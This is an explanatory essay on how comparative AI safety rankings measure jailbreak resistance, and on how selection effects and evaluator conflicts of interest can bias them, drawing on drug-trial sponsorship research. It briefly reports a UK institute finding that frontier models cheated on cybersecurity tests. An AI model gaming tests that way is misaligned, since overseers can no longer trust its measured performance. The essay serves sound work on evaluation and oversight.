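# Selection effects and conflicts of interest in safety rankings of AI models

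## What a comparative safety ranking measures

A comparative safety ranking ranks AI models by how well they resist misuse, or by how safely they behave, on tests that an outside organisation, the evaluator, runs and reports. The models are the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the company or group that makes a model is its developer. Most rankings concern misuse. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. They also filter inputs and outputs and control who may hold an account. Together, these measures are a model's safeguards. A technique that gets past them is called a jailbreak, and testing them by trying to get past them is called red teaming.

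Policymakers have started to rely on outside tests of this sort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, names third-party evaluation as one of the main ways to make the AI industry more transparent. It also describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and says that a rigorous science of AI evaluation is lacking.

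Current safety rankings differ in what they measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to break each one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would come top on refusals alone.

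### One request, from the attack set to the rank

In every worked example from here on, Model A and Model B are invented models from different developers, and their figures are invented too.

An evaluator tests models with an attack set, a collection of harmful requests and attempts to get them answered. One of these requests might ask for help making a toxic gas. The request goes through six steps on its way to a ranking, and somebody makes a choice at each step.

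1. Someone writes or collects the request and decides that answering it would be harmful. Artificial Analysis kept to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment.
2. Someone decides how to put the request to the model: plainly or in disguise, once or many times. The evaluator can replay one fixed attack on every model, or use an adaptive attack, which a tester adjusts to the model at hand.
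3. The request goes to a particular version of the model, with particular settings and with some or all of its safeguards switched on. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on local machines without safety filters. An attacker could do the same, so the choice is reasonable, but one row of the table may then describe a model plus its filters and the next row a model alone.
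4. The model returns an answer, a refusal or an error, and a judge marks the result as a successful attack or not. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model.
5. The evaluator turns the marks into a score, and so has to decide how much each kind of harm should weigh and what to do with runs that went wrong.
6. The evaluator sorts the scores and publishes them, having decided which models to include and whether two close scores deserve different ranks.

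Suppose the attack set holds 100 requests, and the judge marks 12 successes against Model A and 20 against Model B, so Model A ranks as safer. A different and equally defensible choice at any of the six steps might have reversed that order, without anyone cheating. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about harm rates in general. The observed rate depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, and a change in any of the last four alters the rate even if the model stays the same.

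### What the percentage stands for

The 12% and the 20% are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests on which the judge marked the attack a success, under a stated number of attempts. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a tester tries one request in ten ways, the ten tries usually count as one success or one failure, so the rate counts the goals the attacker reached rather than the attacks that worked. The definition has to include the number of attempts because more tries raise the rate on any model whose answers vary.

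Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that people tend to run together when they read such a figure. The first, that 12 is less than 20, describes what happened in the test. The second, that Model A would give in less often than Model B to requests *of this kind*, is an inference from the 100 requests tested to others that were not. The third, that Model A is safer, is an evaluation, and it also depends on whether giving in less often to these requests is a good part of what "safer" ought to mean. Most people who consult rankings want this evaluation, but rankings report the description.

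Getting from one to the other requires an estimand, the exact quantity that a score is meant to estimate. For a jailbreak test, Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a threat model. In computer security a threat model is a statement of who is attacking, what they are after and what they have to work with. Theirs has three parts:

- a success criterion, *s*, which gives the correct verdict on any answer, as an ideal expert would;
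- a distribution, *D*, of the harmful goals that matter, from which one can imagine drawing requests;
- conditions, *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, the estimand is the probability

α = P( *s* = 1 ), for a request drawn from *D* under conditions *C*.

The evaluator can observe neither *s* nor the whole of *D*. What the evaluator has is a judge, *J*, and a finite list of *n* requests, and the attack success rate is the average of the judge's marks:

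ASR = (1/*n*) × (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ).

The two formulas differ because the rate uses *J* in place of *s* and the list in place of *D*. If either substitute is poor, the rate will not accurately estimate the intended quantity.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much a safety ranking depends on its threat model. Its headline figures estimate what a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Such an attacker could break Grok 4.5 in every domain tested for $58, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI adds that for some of the models, a skilled attacker would find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If skill helps more against some models than others, a ranking for amateurs and a ranking for experts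 could differ and both be correct.

The choice of *D* is similarly ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. As Executive Gov summarises the report, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on one fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the broader population of similar questions. The same 100 requests can be used to measure either, but an evaluator who means the broader population should report a wider margin of error, because a different draw of 100 requests might have given a different result.

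### When two scores can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands behind the two scores are quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each score measures its estimand well.

Their illustration of conceptual coherence is a drug trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for patients on the standard one, then concludes that the new drug is better. No medical journal would accept it. If the two drugs were identical and 75% of the surviving patients lived through each year, two-year survival would be 56% (0.75 × 0.75) and three-year survival would be 42%. The new drug would appear better by 14 percentage points, and enrolling a million patients would not remove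 that gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-cited work on jailbreaks had compared methods given different numbers of attempts, including a paper that set one method's single try against another method's best of 392. A safety ranking would have the same fault if Model A's score were the chance of a jailbreak within one attempt and Model B's were the chance within ten.

Measurements can be invalid even when the estimands match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which models complied between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak. Some of the requests seem innocuous, such as those asking how subscriptions to adult websites work or for tips on dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly breached OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were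 plainly acceptable. Answering those two helpfully still lowered a model's safety score. A judge that errs more often on one model's answers than on another's similarly undermines the validity of a ranking.

A score can also reliably measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply the rule exactly and get the same result every time, but the result would have no bearing on safety. Real success criteria are more relevant than this, but refusal is only a rough proxy for safety, and researchers increasingly question it.

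The framework is nearly a matter of definition, so its validity does not depend on any experiment. For the case studies, Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 2, a model now several generations old, and drew their examples from academic papers that mostly compare attack methods. The case studies show that such errors happen in respected work, but not how often they occur in the rankings of 2026. Chouldechova and colleagues also found a practical obstacle in their literature review, where papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. An evaluator usually cannot repair a bad comparison afterwards unless the logs cover the test in very fine detail.

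### Random error and bias

Random error is the part of a score that would change if the evaluator repeated the whole test with a fresh draw of requests. It shrinks as the sample grows. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent requests, the standard error, or typical size of the random error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a rate of 20%, that is 4 percentage points with 100 requests and 0.4 points with 10,000. In the example above, Model A's 12 and Model B's 20 out of 100 differ by 8 points, with a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, so the order could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests per model and the same rates, the margin falls to about 3 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

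Bias is an error that is in the same direction on every repetition, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If the true rate is 20% for both models but something in the set-up adds 5 points to Model B's score, Model B will average 25% however large the sample is.

| Requests per model | Gap the evaluator should expect to see | 95% margin from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | ± 11.6 points |
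| 1,000 | 5 points | ± 3.7 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | ± 1.2 points |

With 100 requests, a careful evaluator would probably call the result a tie, which happens to be correct, but with 10,000 they would report a seemingly certain difference that does not exist. The margins of error in rankings normally cover only random error, so a narrow margin is no evidence that the order is right.

Sample size still matters, especially near the top of a ranking, where successful attacks are rare. Kaur calculates how much evidence a test provides when a model gives no harmful answers. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent requests without a failure, so that result is good evidence against a rate that high. For rarer harms, a test without failures provides very little evidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests is 0.77 times as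 likely to get through 520 requests without a failure as one that fails once in 2,000, and a ratio of 1 would provide no evidence for distinguishing them. Kaur concludes, against more pessimistic critics, that benchmarks do support some claims and that one can calculate which. That seems right, but the calculation takes the scoring rule as given and assumes the trials are roughly independent, so it estimates random error but not bias.

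Sending more requests also doesn't help if the attacks succeed equally often against good and bad safeguards. In another of Kaur's examples, an attack procedure elicits harm 90% of the time from both risky and acceptable models. Despite this high success rate, a failed attack gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

### Selection effects and conflicts of interest

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the choice of what to test, count or publish is related to the result. It is one source of bias, and it can occur even when no one has a motive to distort the result.

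Suppose a university group with no ties to any developer sends 100 requests to each of two models, and each model gives harmful help on 20. Model A refuses the other 80 in words. Model B refuses 40 in words, and an outer filter cuts the connection on the remaining 40, which also prevents harmful help. The group's script treats a broken connection as a technical fault and drops it from the count. Model A's measured rate of harmful help is therefore 20 out of 100, or 20%, while Model B's is 20 out of 60, or 33%. Model B looks less safe because the script dropped half of its successful defences, though nobody in the group had a reason to favour Model A.

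A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result, whether or not it changes the result. Suppose Model A's developer pays for the same test, and the evaluator counts a cut connection as a refusal. Both models now score 20%, and those numbers are correct despite the conflict. Chouldechova and colleagues also have a conflict of interest. Their paper discloses that they are all full-time employees of Microsoft, and a company that sells AI systems has something to gain from the argument that attack success rates are a poor basis for comparing systems. This doesn't weaken their algebra, since anyone can check it. The tie deserves some thought when assessing their choice of which papers to criticise, because that choice is harder to check.

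Different kinds of evaluator have different ties. FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits, although the latter's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has experts grade whole companies rather than rank models. Gray Swan is a security company that also runs prize contests for breaking leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Its American counterpart, a centre at NIST now called CAISI, contributed to a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an academic project at Stanford, put 24 models through five benchmarks. The tie is plainest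 when a developer tests a rival's model beside its own.

Some evaluators fit none of these categories. Artificial Analysis, a commercial benchmarking company, worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop the risk taxonomy that accompanies its index, and both partners release their own models.

A benchmark's publisher can have an interest in the results without having an interest in which model ranks first. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, advertises leading attack success rates on models from every provider. Such a company has a reason to want high rates for all models, which could inflate every score without changing the order of the models.

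## What drug trials show about sponsors and results

It is impossible to tell from a single ranking whether a conflict of interest changed it. Finding a pattern requires many comparisons, some paid for by a party with a stake in the result and some not. AI safety testing does not yet have enough of these, but medicine does. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and most published trials name their sponsor, meaning whoever paid for the work or supplied resources such as staff and materials. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have been counting how often trials favour their sponsors.

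*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest count, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Company-sponsored studies had favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of company-sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

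The pattern also appears in recent and influential trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials, of which 409 had at least some company money. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by companies (92.1%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (about 80%). These figures compare full with partial company funding and don't cover trials with no company money. The most cited trials may also include more successes than trials in general. Siena and colleagues write that their results don't necessarily prove bias.

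### Trials of one company's drug against another's

The closest medical parallel to a safety ranking is the head-to-head trial, which compares two active treatments rather than a treatment and a placebo. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) covers 42 reports of such trials among the newer schizophrenia drugs. Thirty of the reports had an abstract and a sponsor that made one of the drugs. The researchers replaced the drug names in those abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and masked the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed every time, and chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. The proportion was nearly the same among the peer-reviewed abstracts (19 of 21).

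Heres and colleagues also compared trials of the same two drugs with different sponsors, and the winner tended to change with the sponsor. Olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone at the same thing, so at least some of these trials must have measured different things or measured them badly. Sponsors therefore can't have reached a 90% success rate simply by funding only trials of drugs that really are better.

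Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) extended the question to all of medicine in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*. They took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies sponsored 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of the participants. A result counted as favourable if it supported the experimental treatment, which is usually the sponsor's. Results were favourable in 83.3% of company-sponsored trials, compared with 58.6% of those funded by nonprofit institutions. After adjustment for sample size and design, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high in company-funded trials (1.6 to 4.7).

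Rival companies almost never paid for trials together, which might have helped keep each other honest. Only 23 of the 182 trials had more than one company sponsor, and in most of those the companies shared a product or one company owned both products. Flacco and colleagues found three trials in which two companies jointly paid to compare their own drugs with each other.

Part of the companies' success came from an easier test. A superiority trial has to show that the new drug is better than the old one, while a noninferiority trial only has to show that it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Of the 57 company-sponsored trials that set out to show noninferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) replied to Flacco and colleagues in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*. They reported that 83% of 175 earlier noninferiority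 comparisons had also come out favourably, with no important difference between funders. Whether company funding further raises the chance of a favourable result in these trials is in dispute, but the design clearly makes such a result likely.

The same design would work in an AI comparison. Suppose Model A gives harmful help on 25% of requests and Model B on 20%, and Model A's developer announces in advance that a gap of under 10 points will count as "no less safe". With 1,000 requests per model, the evaluator should expect to measure a gap of 5 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 8.7 points, which is under 10, so Model A would pass even though it gives harmful help a quarter more often than Model B.

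### How the choices favour a sponsor

Two of the researchers on the schizophrenia study read the full trial reports to find out how sponsors' drugs kept winning, and noted anything that might have biased the results. The two knew who the sponsors were, and Heres and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. They describe most of the problems as subtle and do not think sponsors set out to mislead anyone.

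The dose of the rival drug is the clearest case. By the mid-1990s several studies had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more movement disorders and no extra benefit above that. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 milligrams. Competitors' trials consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12. Too high a dose makes a drug harder to tolerate and may make it less effective. Other trials gave too little of the rival drug. Several capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams a day, although 20 was the most effective dose. Some gave clozapine at average doses below 400 milligrams to patients with resistant illness, for whom 600 or even 900 had worked well. A sponsor could often defend such a dose by citing the manufacturer's package insert.

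A short trial also gives olanzapine a head start over risperidone and clozapine, because doctors can start olanzapine at full strength but have to raise the doses of the other two in steps.

A model's settings and filters can affect an AI test as dose affects a drug trial. Suppose Models A and B are equally safe. Each gives harmful help on 12% of requests with the settings its developer recommends for sensitive uses, and on 20% with the default settings. Developer A pays for a comparison and explains how to set up its own model, so the evaluator runs Model A with the recommended settings and Model B with the defaults. Model A appears safer, with a rate of 12% against 20%. If Developer B pays for a comparison and does the same, Model B wins by the same margin. With 1,000 requests per model, chance could not plausibly explain either result, and neither comparison involves fabricated data.

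As a remedy for drug trials, Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor what dose and schedule its own drug should have. Alternatively, they suggest having outside experts choose the dose and naming those experts in the report. An evaluator of AI models could similarly ask every developer for its recommended settings before testing begins.

The sponsor also chooses the comparator, the drug its own is tested against. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, describe this in trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. AstraZeneca, whose rosuvastatin reached the US market in 2003, paid for every head-to-head trial against Pfizer's older atorvastatin. Pfizer paid for most of the trials of atorvastatin against still older statins. Each result may be accurate, but the companies chose which drugs were compared. A developer that compares its new model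 with a rival's model from last year is making much the same choice.

A trial can put a long-established drug at a disadvantage by including patients for whom it has already failed. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when trials compared it with several newer drugs, so some of the patients may already have taken it without success. Heres and colleagues found that researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients. The equivalent in AI is an attack set with many requests that have already got past one of the models.

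A sponsor can also pick an outcome on which its drug is bound to do well. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial about weight gain that compares a drug known to have little effect on weight with one known to cause a lot of weight gain. The trial may report the difference correctly, but the result was predictable. Trials that favor different drugs can both be right if one drug controls symptoms better and the other has milder side effects. In that case the trials have different estimands, meaning they estimate different quantities, and neither result shows which drug is better overall.

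Researchers must also choose how to handle patients who drop out. They can analyse only the patients who remained, or they can carry each missing patient's last score forward to the end of the trial. In one trial, the second method showed no significant difference between the drugs, but the report presented the result of the first in detail as significant. The evaluator in the earlier example of Models A and B faces the same problem when deciding whether to count the cut connections.

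Finally, bias can enter when results are written up. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Heres and colleagues describe an abstract that gave full details of a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did better, but mentioned those on which it did worse without reporting whether the differences were significant. They also found companies presenting one trial at several conferences with different first authors, which made it look like several independent trials.

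The table matches these choices with their counterparts in AI testing. The right-hand column is an inference from the drug evidence, since none of these researchers tested AI models.

| Choice in a drug trial | How it can favour the sponsor | Counterpart in an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of the rival drug | Too much causes side effects, too little weakens the drug | Settings, version and filters of each model |
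| Comparator | The rival is older or weaker | Which developers' models to include, and how recent |
| Patients | The rival has already failed some of them | Requests that have already got past one model |
| Outcome | The sponsor's drug is known to do well on it | Kinds of harm, and number of attempts allowed |
| Missing data | The report features the analysis that shows a difference | Whether errors and cut connections count |
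| Noninferiority margin | A clearly worse drug can still pass | Gap within which two models count as equally safe |
| Wording | The conclusion goes further than the result | Headline, summary and announcement |

### Evidence on the other side

Company trials are not generally sloppy. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. Company-sponsored studies more often did well on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is taking which drug. They also tend to be larger. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, the median company trial had 419 participants and the median nonprofit trial had 212. The nine schizophrenia trials without company money had 9 to 113 patients per group, and some were too small to detect a real difference.

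This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the standard checks assess whether researchers carried out a trial properly, and most of the choices in the table come before that. Researchers can randomise and blind patients perfectly and still give one group the wrong dose. Lundh and colleagues conclude that standard assessments can't explain the bias they found. But the independent trials also have a problem, since the small ones can easily rank two drugs in the wrong order by chance.

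The best evidence against a sponsor effect comes from Naci and colleagues. Earlier research had found that head-to-head trials of statins tended to favour the sponsor's product, and Naci and colleagues asked whether the drugs and doses themselves could explain this. They combined 183 trials, 146 of them company-sponsored, in a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share. For example, a trial of drug A against placebo and a trial of drug B against placebo together give an estimate of A against B. They analysed each drug at each dose separately, then compared company-sponsored trials with the rest.

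Naci and colleagues found no systematic difference. The average gap in cholesterol reduction was 1.77 milligrams per decilitre, with an interval from about 11 in one direction to nearly 8 in the other. The earlier counts had seemed to favour sponsors because some statins at some doses lower cholesterol more than others. Naci and colleagues also object to those counts in principle, because counting how often the sponsor's drug wins can't show that a trial got the size of an effect wrong.

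That objection is a good one, and it applies to several of the figures above. But the statin result may not carry over to other fields, and Naci and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. The interval is wide. Cholesterol is an objective laboratory measurement that leaves little room for judgment. And the effect of a statin's dose is so well known that a company could hardly get away with testing a rival's product at an unfair dose.

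Results on statins look different where researchers have more room for judgment. Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues (2013), in *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, reviewed 75 economic studies, which depend heavily on assumptions about prices, patients and future health. None of the 54 conclusions from company-sponsored studies was neutral or unfavourable, compared with 13 of the 35 from other studies. Measuring an attack success rate probably involves more judgment than reading a cholesterol level but less than building an economic model, since the judge has to decide what counts as harmful help.

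Gartlehner, Morgan and colleagues (2010) looked at head-to-head trials of antidepressants in *The effect of study sponsorship on a systematically evaluated body of evidence* and described the sponsor effect as modest.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 studies of statins and artery disease in animals. The average effect was much larger in studies without company money (1.99 standard deviations) than in studies with it (0.73). Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company may be better off underestimating a drug before human trials begin, because it would lose money on expensive trials of a drug that doesn't work. This explanation is a guess, and only three of the 19 company-backed studies had no other source of funds. Despite the smaller average effect, 18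 of those 19 studies reached conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 studies with other sponsors.

Companies did seem to get the results they wanted in laboratory studies of a group of anaemia drugs that doctors suspected of helping tumours grow. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) reports that 32 of 34 studies by independent researchers found that the drugs could trigger signals linked to cancer growth, while none of the ten studies by researchers whom the manufacturers funded or employed found this. Together with the statin studies, this suggests working out which result would benefit a sponsor before assuming the direction of any bias.

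### From association to cause

Flacco and colleagues list four possible explanations for the link between sponsors and favourable results. Company trials may be more rigorous and so succeed more often. Companies may choose to test drugs that already look promising. They may choose doses, comparators and outcomes that suit them. Finally, they may leave unfavourable trials unpublished, as happened with antidepressants. Flacco and colleagues thought it impossible to say how much each explanation contributes.

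Sismondo (2021) argues in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that independent funders have no reason to push results in any particular direction, so the difference that Lundh and colleagues found must be the effect of company money. This inference is hasty, because if companies are good at choosing drugs that work, their trials will succeed more often even if none of them is distorted.

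A better way to find the cause is to compare trials that test exactly the same combination of drugs but have sponsors with different interests. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) does this for psychiatric drugs. A drug appeared substantially more effective if its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Real differences between drugs can't explain this, because the drugs were the same. The observable features of the trials didn't explain it either, but selective publication explained an important part of it.

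A sponsored result can still be correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone and quetiapine did, and that risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine did. Two of the three victories in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper therefore hold up on symptoms, but quetiapine's over olanzapine does not. Excluding every sponsored trial would have discarded good evidence along with the bad.

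A sponsor's control over a trial may matter more than its funding. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined research on 2,725 trials and measured the size of the reported effects rather than the number of favorable results. They found no significant link between commercial funding and effect size overall. But where there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the trial, the reported effects were exaggerated by 12% on average (3% to 21%). They had planned this comparison in advance but say the finding needs confirmation.

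This fits Sismondo's account of how drug companies work. Companies, or contractors they hire, usually design, run, analyse and write up company-sponsored trials, even when the named authors include academics. Contract research organisations receive roughly 70 to 75% of what the industry spends on trials. On this view, the main problem is that the sponsor makes most of the decisions itself, rather than that its money tempts an independent scientist.

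I think it would be unsafe to turn the "sponsor effect" in medicine into a fixed discount, such as marking down every sponsored result by a quarter.

The effect of sponsorship ranges from undetectable for cholesterol readings to large enough to reverse which schizophrenia drug comes out ahead. It seems to depend on how many decisions the sponsor makes and how much judgment is needed to assess the outcome.

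### Where the analogy with AI fails

These studies all covered medical research, so they can't show whether funding bias exists in AI safety rankings or how large it is. They do show which choices to check, but three differences make even that comparison imperfect.

Heres and colleagues could compare trials of olanzapine and risperidone from different years because the molecules had not changed. An AI developer, however, may change a model or its filters from one week to the next. If two rankings put Models A and B in opposite orders a month apart, either the sponsor or an update might explain the difference.

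The small number of developers also makes an effect of sponsorship hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between company and nonprofit trials in Flacco and colleagues' sample (83.3% against 58.6%), a researcher would need about 50 sponsored rankings and 50 independent ones. Rankings that keep testing the same few companies' models would not count as separate pieces of evidence. If one developer sponsors many comparisons and also makes unusually safe models, its wins are weak evidence about the effect of its sponsorship.

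Publishing a drug trial does not change schizophrenia, but attackers adapt to published safety rankings. They can learn from a ranking which attacks worked and improve on them, while the developer can use it to block those same attacks. A ranking might therefore be unbiased on the day of the test and wrong a few weeks later. The drug studies did not test for this kind of error.

It is easier to check whether a suspected flaw affected the result of an AI test than of a drug trial. Heres and colleagues note that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could prove that the flaw had affected the result. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting hundreds of patients and waiting for months. An AI evaluator who has kept the requests and can still access the same model versions can run the comparison once with Developer A's preferred settings and once with Developer B's, and see whether the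 ranking changes.

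## Choosing who runs the comparison and who pays

The drug trials suggest that a sponsor's control over a comparison matters more than its money. Whoever commissions a safety ranking therefore has to decide, before anyone picks an attack, who will make the other decisions and what they stand to gain or lose from the result. Ideally, the evaluator would have no ties to developers, but few such evaluators exist. The people who know how to test these systems have often worked for a developer or could get a job at one, and developers own the models.

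### Which way each tie pushes

A conflict of interest changes the order of a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. For example, an evaluator who owns shares in Developer A has a reason to make Model A look better than Model B. The directions of bias described below are inferences from incentives, since nobody has measured these effects in AI rankings.

| Tie | Likely push | Effect on the order |
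|---|---|---|
| Fee from Developer A | Model A looks safer | Favours A, especially if A may commission more work |
| Shares in Developer A | Model A looks safer | Favours A |
| Donations from A's staff | Model A looks safer | Favours A, if the donors care about the result |
| Free computing from A | Gratitude helps A, but cheap testing exposes more of its faults | Unclear |
| Hope of future access to A's systems | Findings about A come out softer or later | Favours developers that grant special access |
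| Hope of a job at A | Model A looks safer, unless breaking it is the way to get noticed | Unclear |
| A rival's stake in the evaluator | Model A looks less safe | Favours the rival |
| Security products to sell | Every model looks less safe | None, unless the product protects only some of the models |

Developers charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, so free tokens are worth money to an evaluator. But they can hurt the developer that provides them. If Developer A gives the evaluator free tokens and Developer B does not, the evaluator can afford, for example, ten attempts per request on Model A and only three on Model B. Model A will then probably have the higher attack success rate.

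Even if an evaluator's fee is fixed, their next contract might depend on the result, and so might their access to models. An evaluator who buys ordinary access, as any customer can, has less to lose than one who needs a developer's permission to send harmful requests or to see a model before release.

A sponsor also doesn't need to influence an evaluator if it can choose which one to hire. Suppose five honest evaluators each attack models in their own way. They measure Model B's attack success rate as 8 points lower than Model A's, 3 points lower, the same, 4 points higher and 7 points higher, for an average difference of zero. Developer A has read the evaluators' earlier work, hires the last one, and truthfully announces that an outside evaluator found its model 7 points safer. With 1,000 requests per model and rates near 20%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the result looks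 reliable. Rules about shares and fees would not prevent this, because none of the five evaluators did anything wrong.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have written a standard of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of third-party evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. It published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The document comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its rules on independence cover three things:

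- **Control (section 2.2).** The company whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **A written policy (section 2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations, and follow it.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. One item covers equity, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Another asks whether anyone on the evaluation staff simultaneously works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

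Of the three rules in AEF-1, only the one on control forbids a tie, while the other two require evaluators to document their ties. An evaluator could therefore meet all three while getting much of its income from people with a stake in the result. That may be a sensible minimum for a young field, but compliance with AEF-1 is better evidence of openness than of freedom from conflicts.

The Forum set stricter terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the heads of FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis. It concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They study one company rather than rank several, but most of the letter's five conditions would suit a ranking too:

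1. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
2. Each developer should bring in several evaluators, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or intellectual property.
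4. The company should not be able to retaliate over unflattering findings, either in court or by causing the evaluator's funding to dry up.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work inside the company.

The first condition rules out only fees that depend on the findings. The third leaves a good deal to the company's discretion. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move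 faster.

That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment of evidence it can't see, which makes the evaluator's ties matter more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing evidence because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. A ranking's evaluator can usually share its evidence more easily, because most of it is requests and answers that the evaluator produced itself. If qualified outsiders can inspect these, they can check a suspect result instead of arguing about the evaluator's motives.

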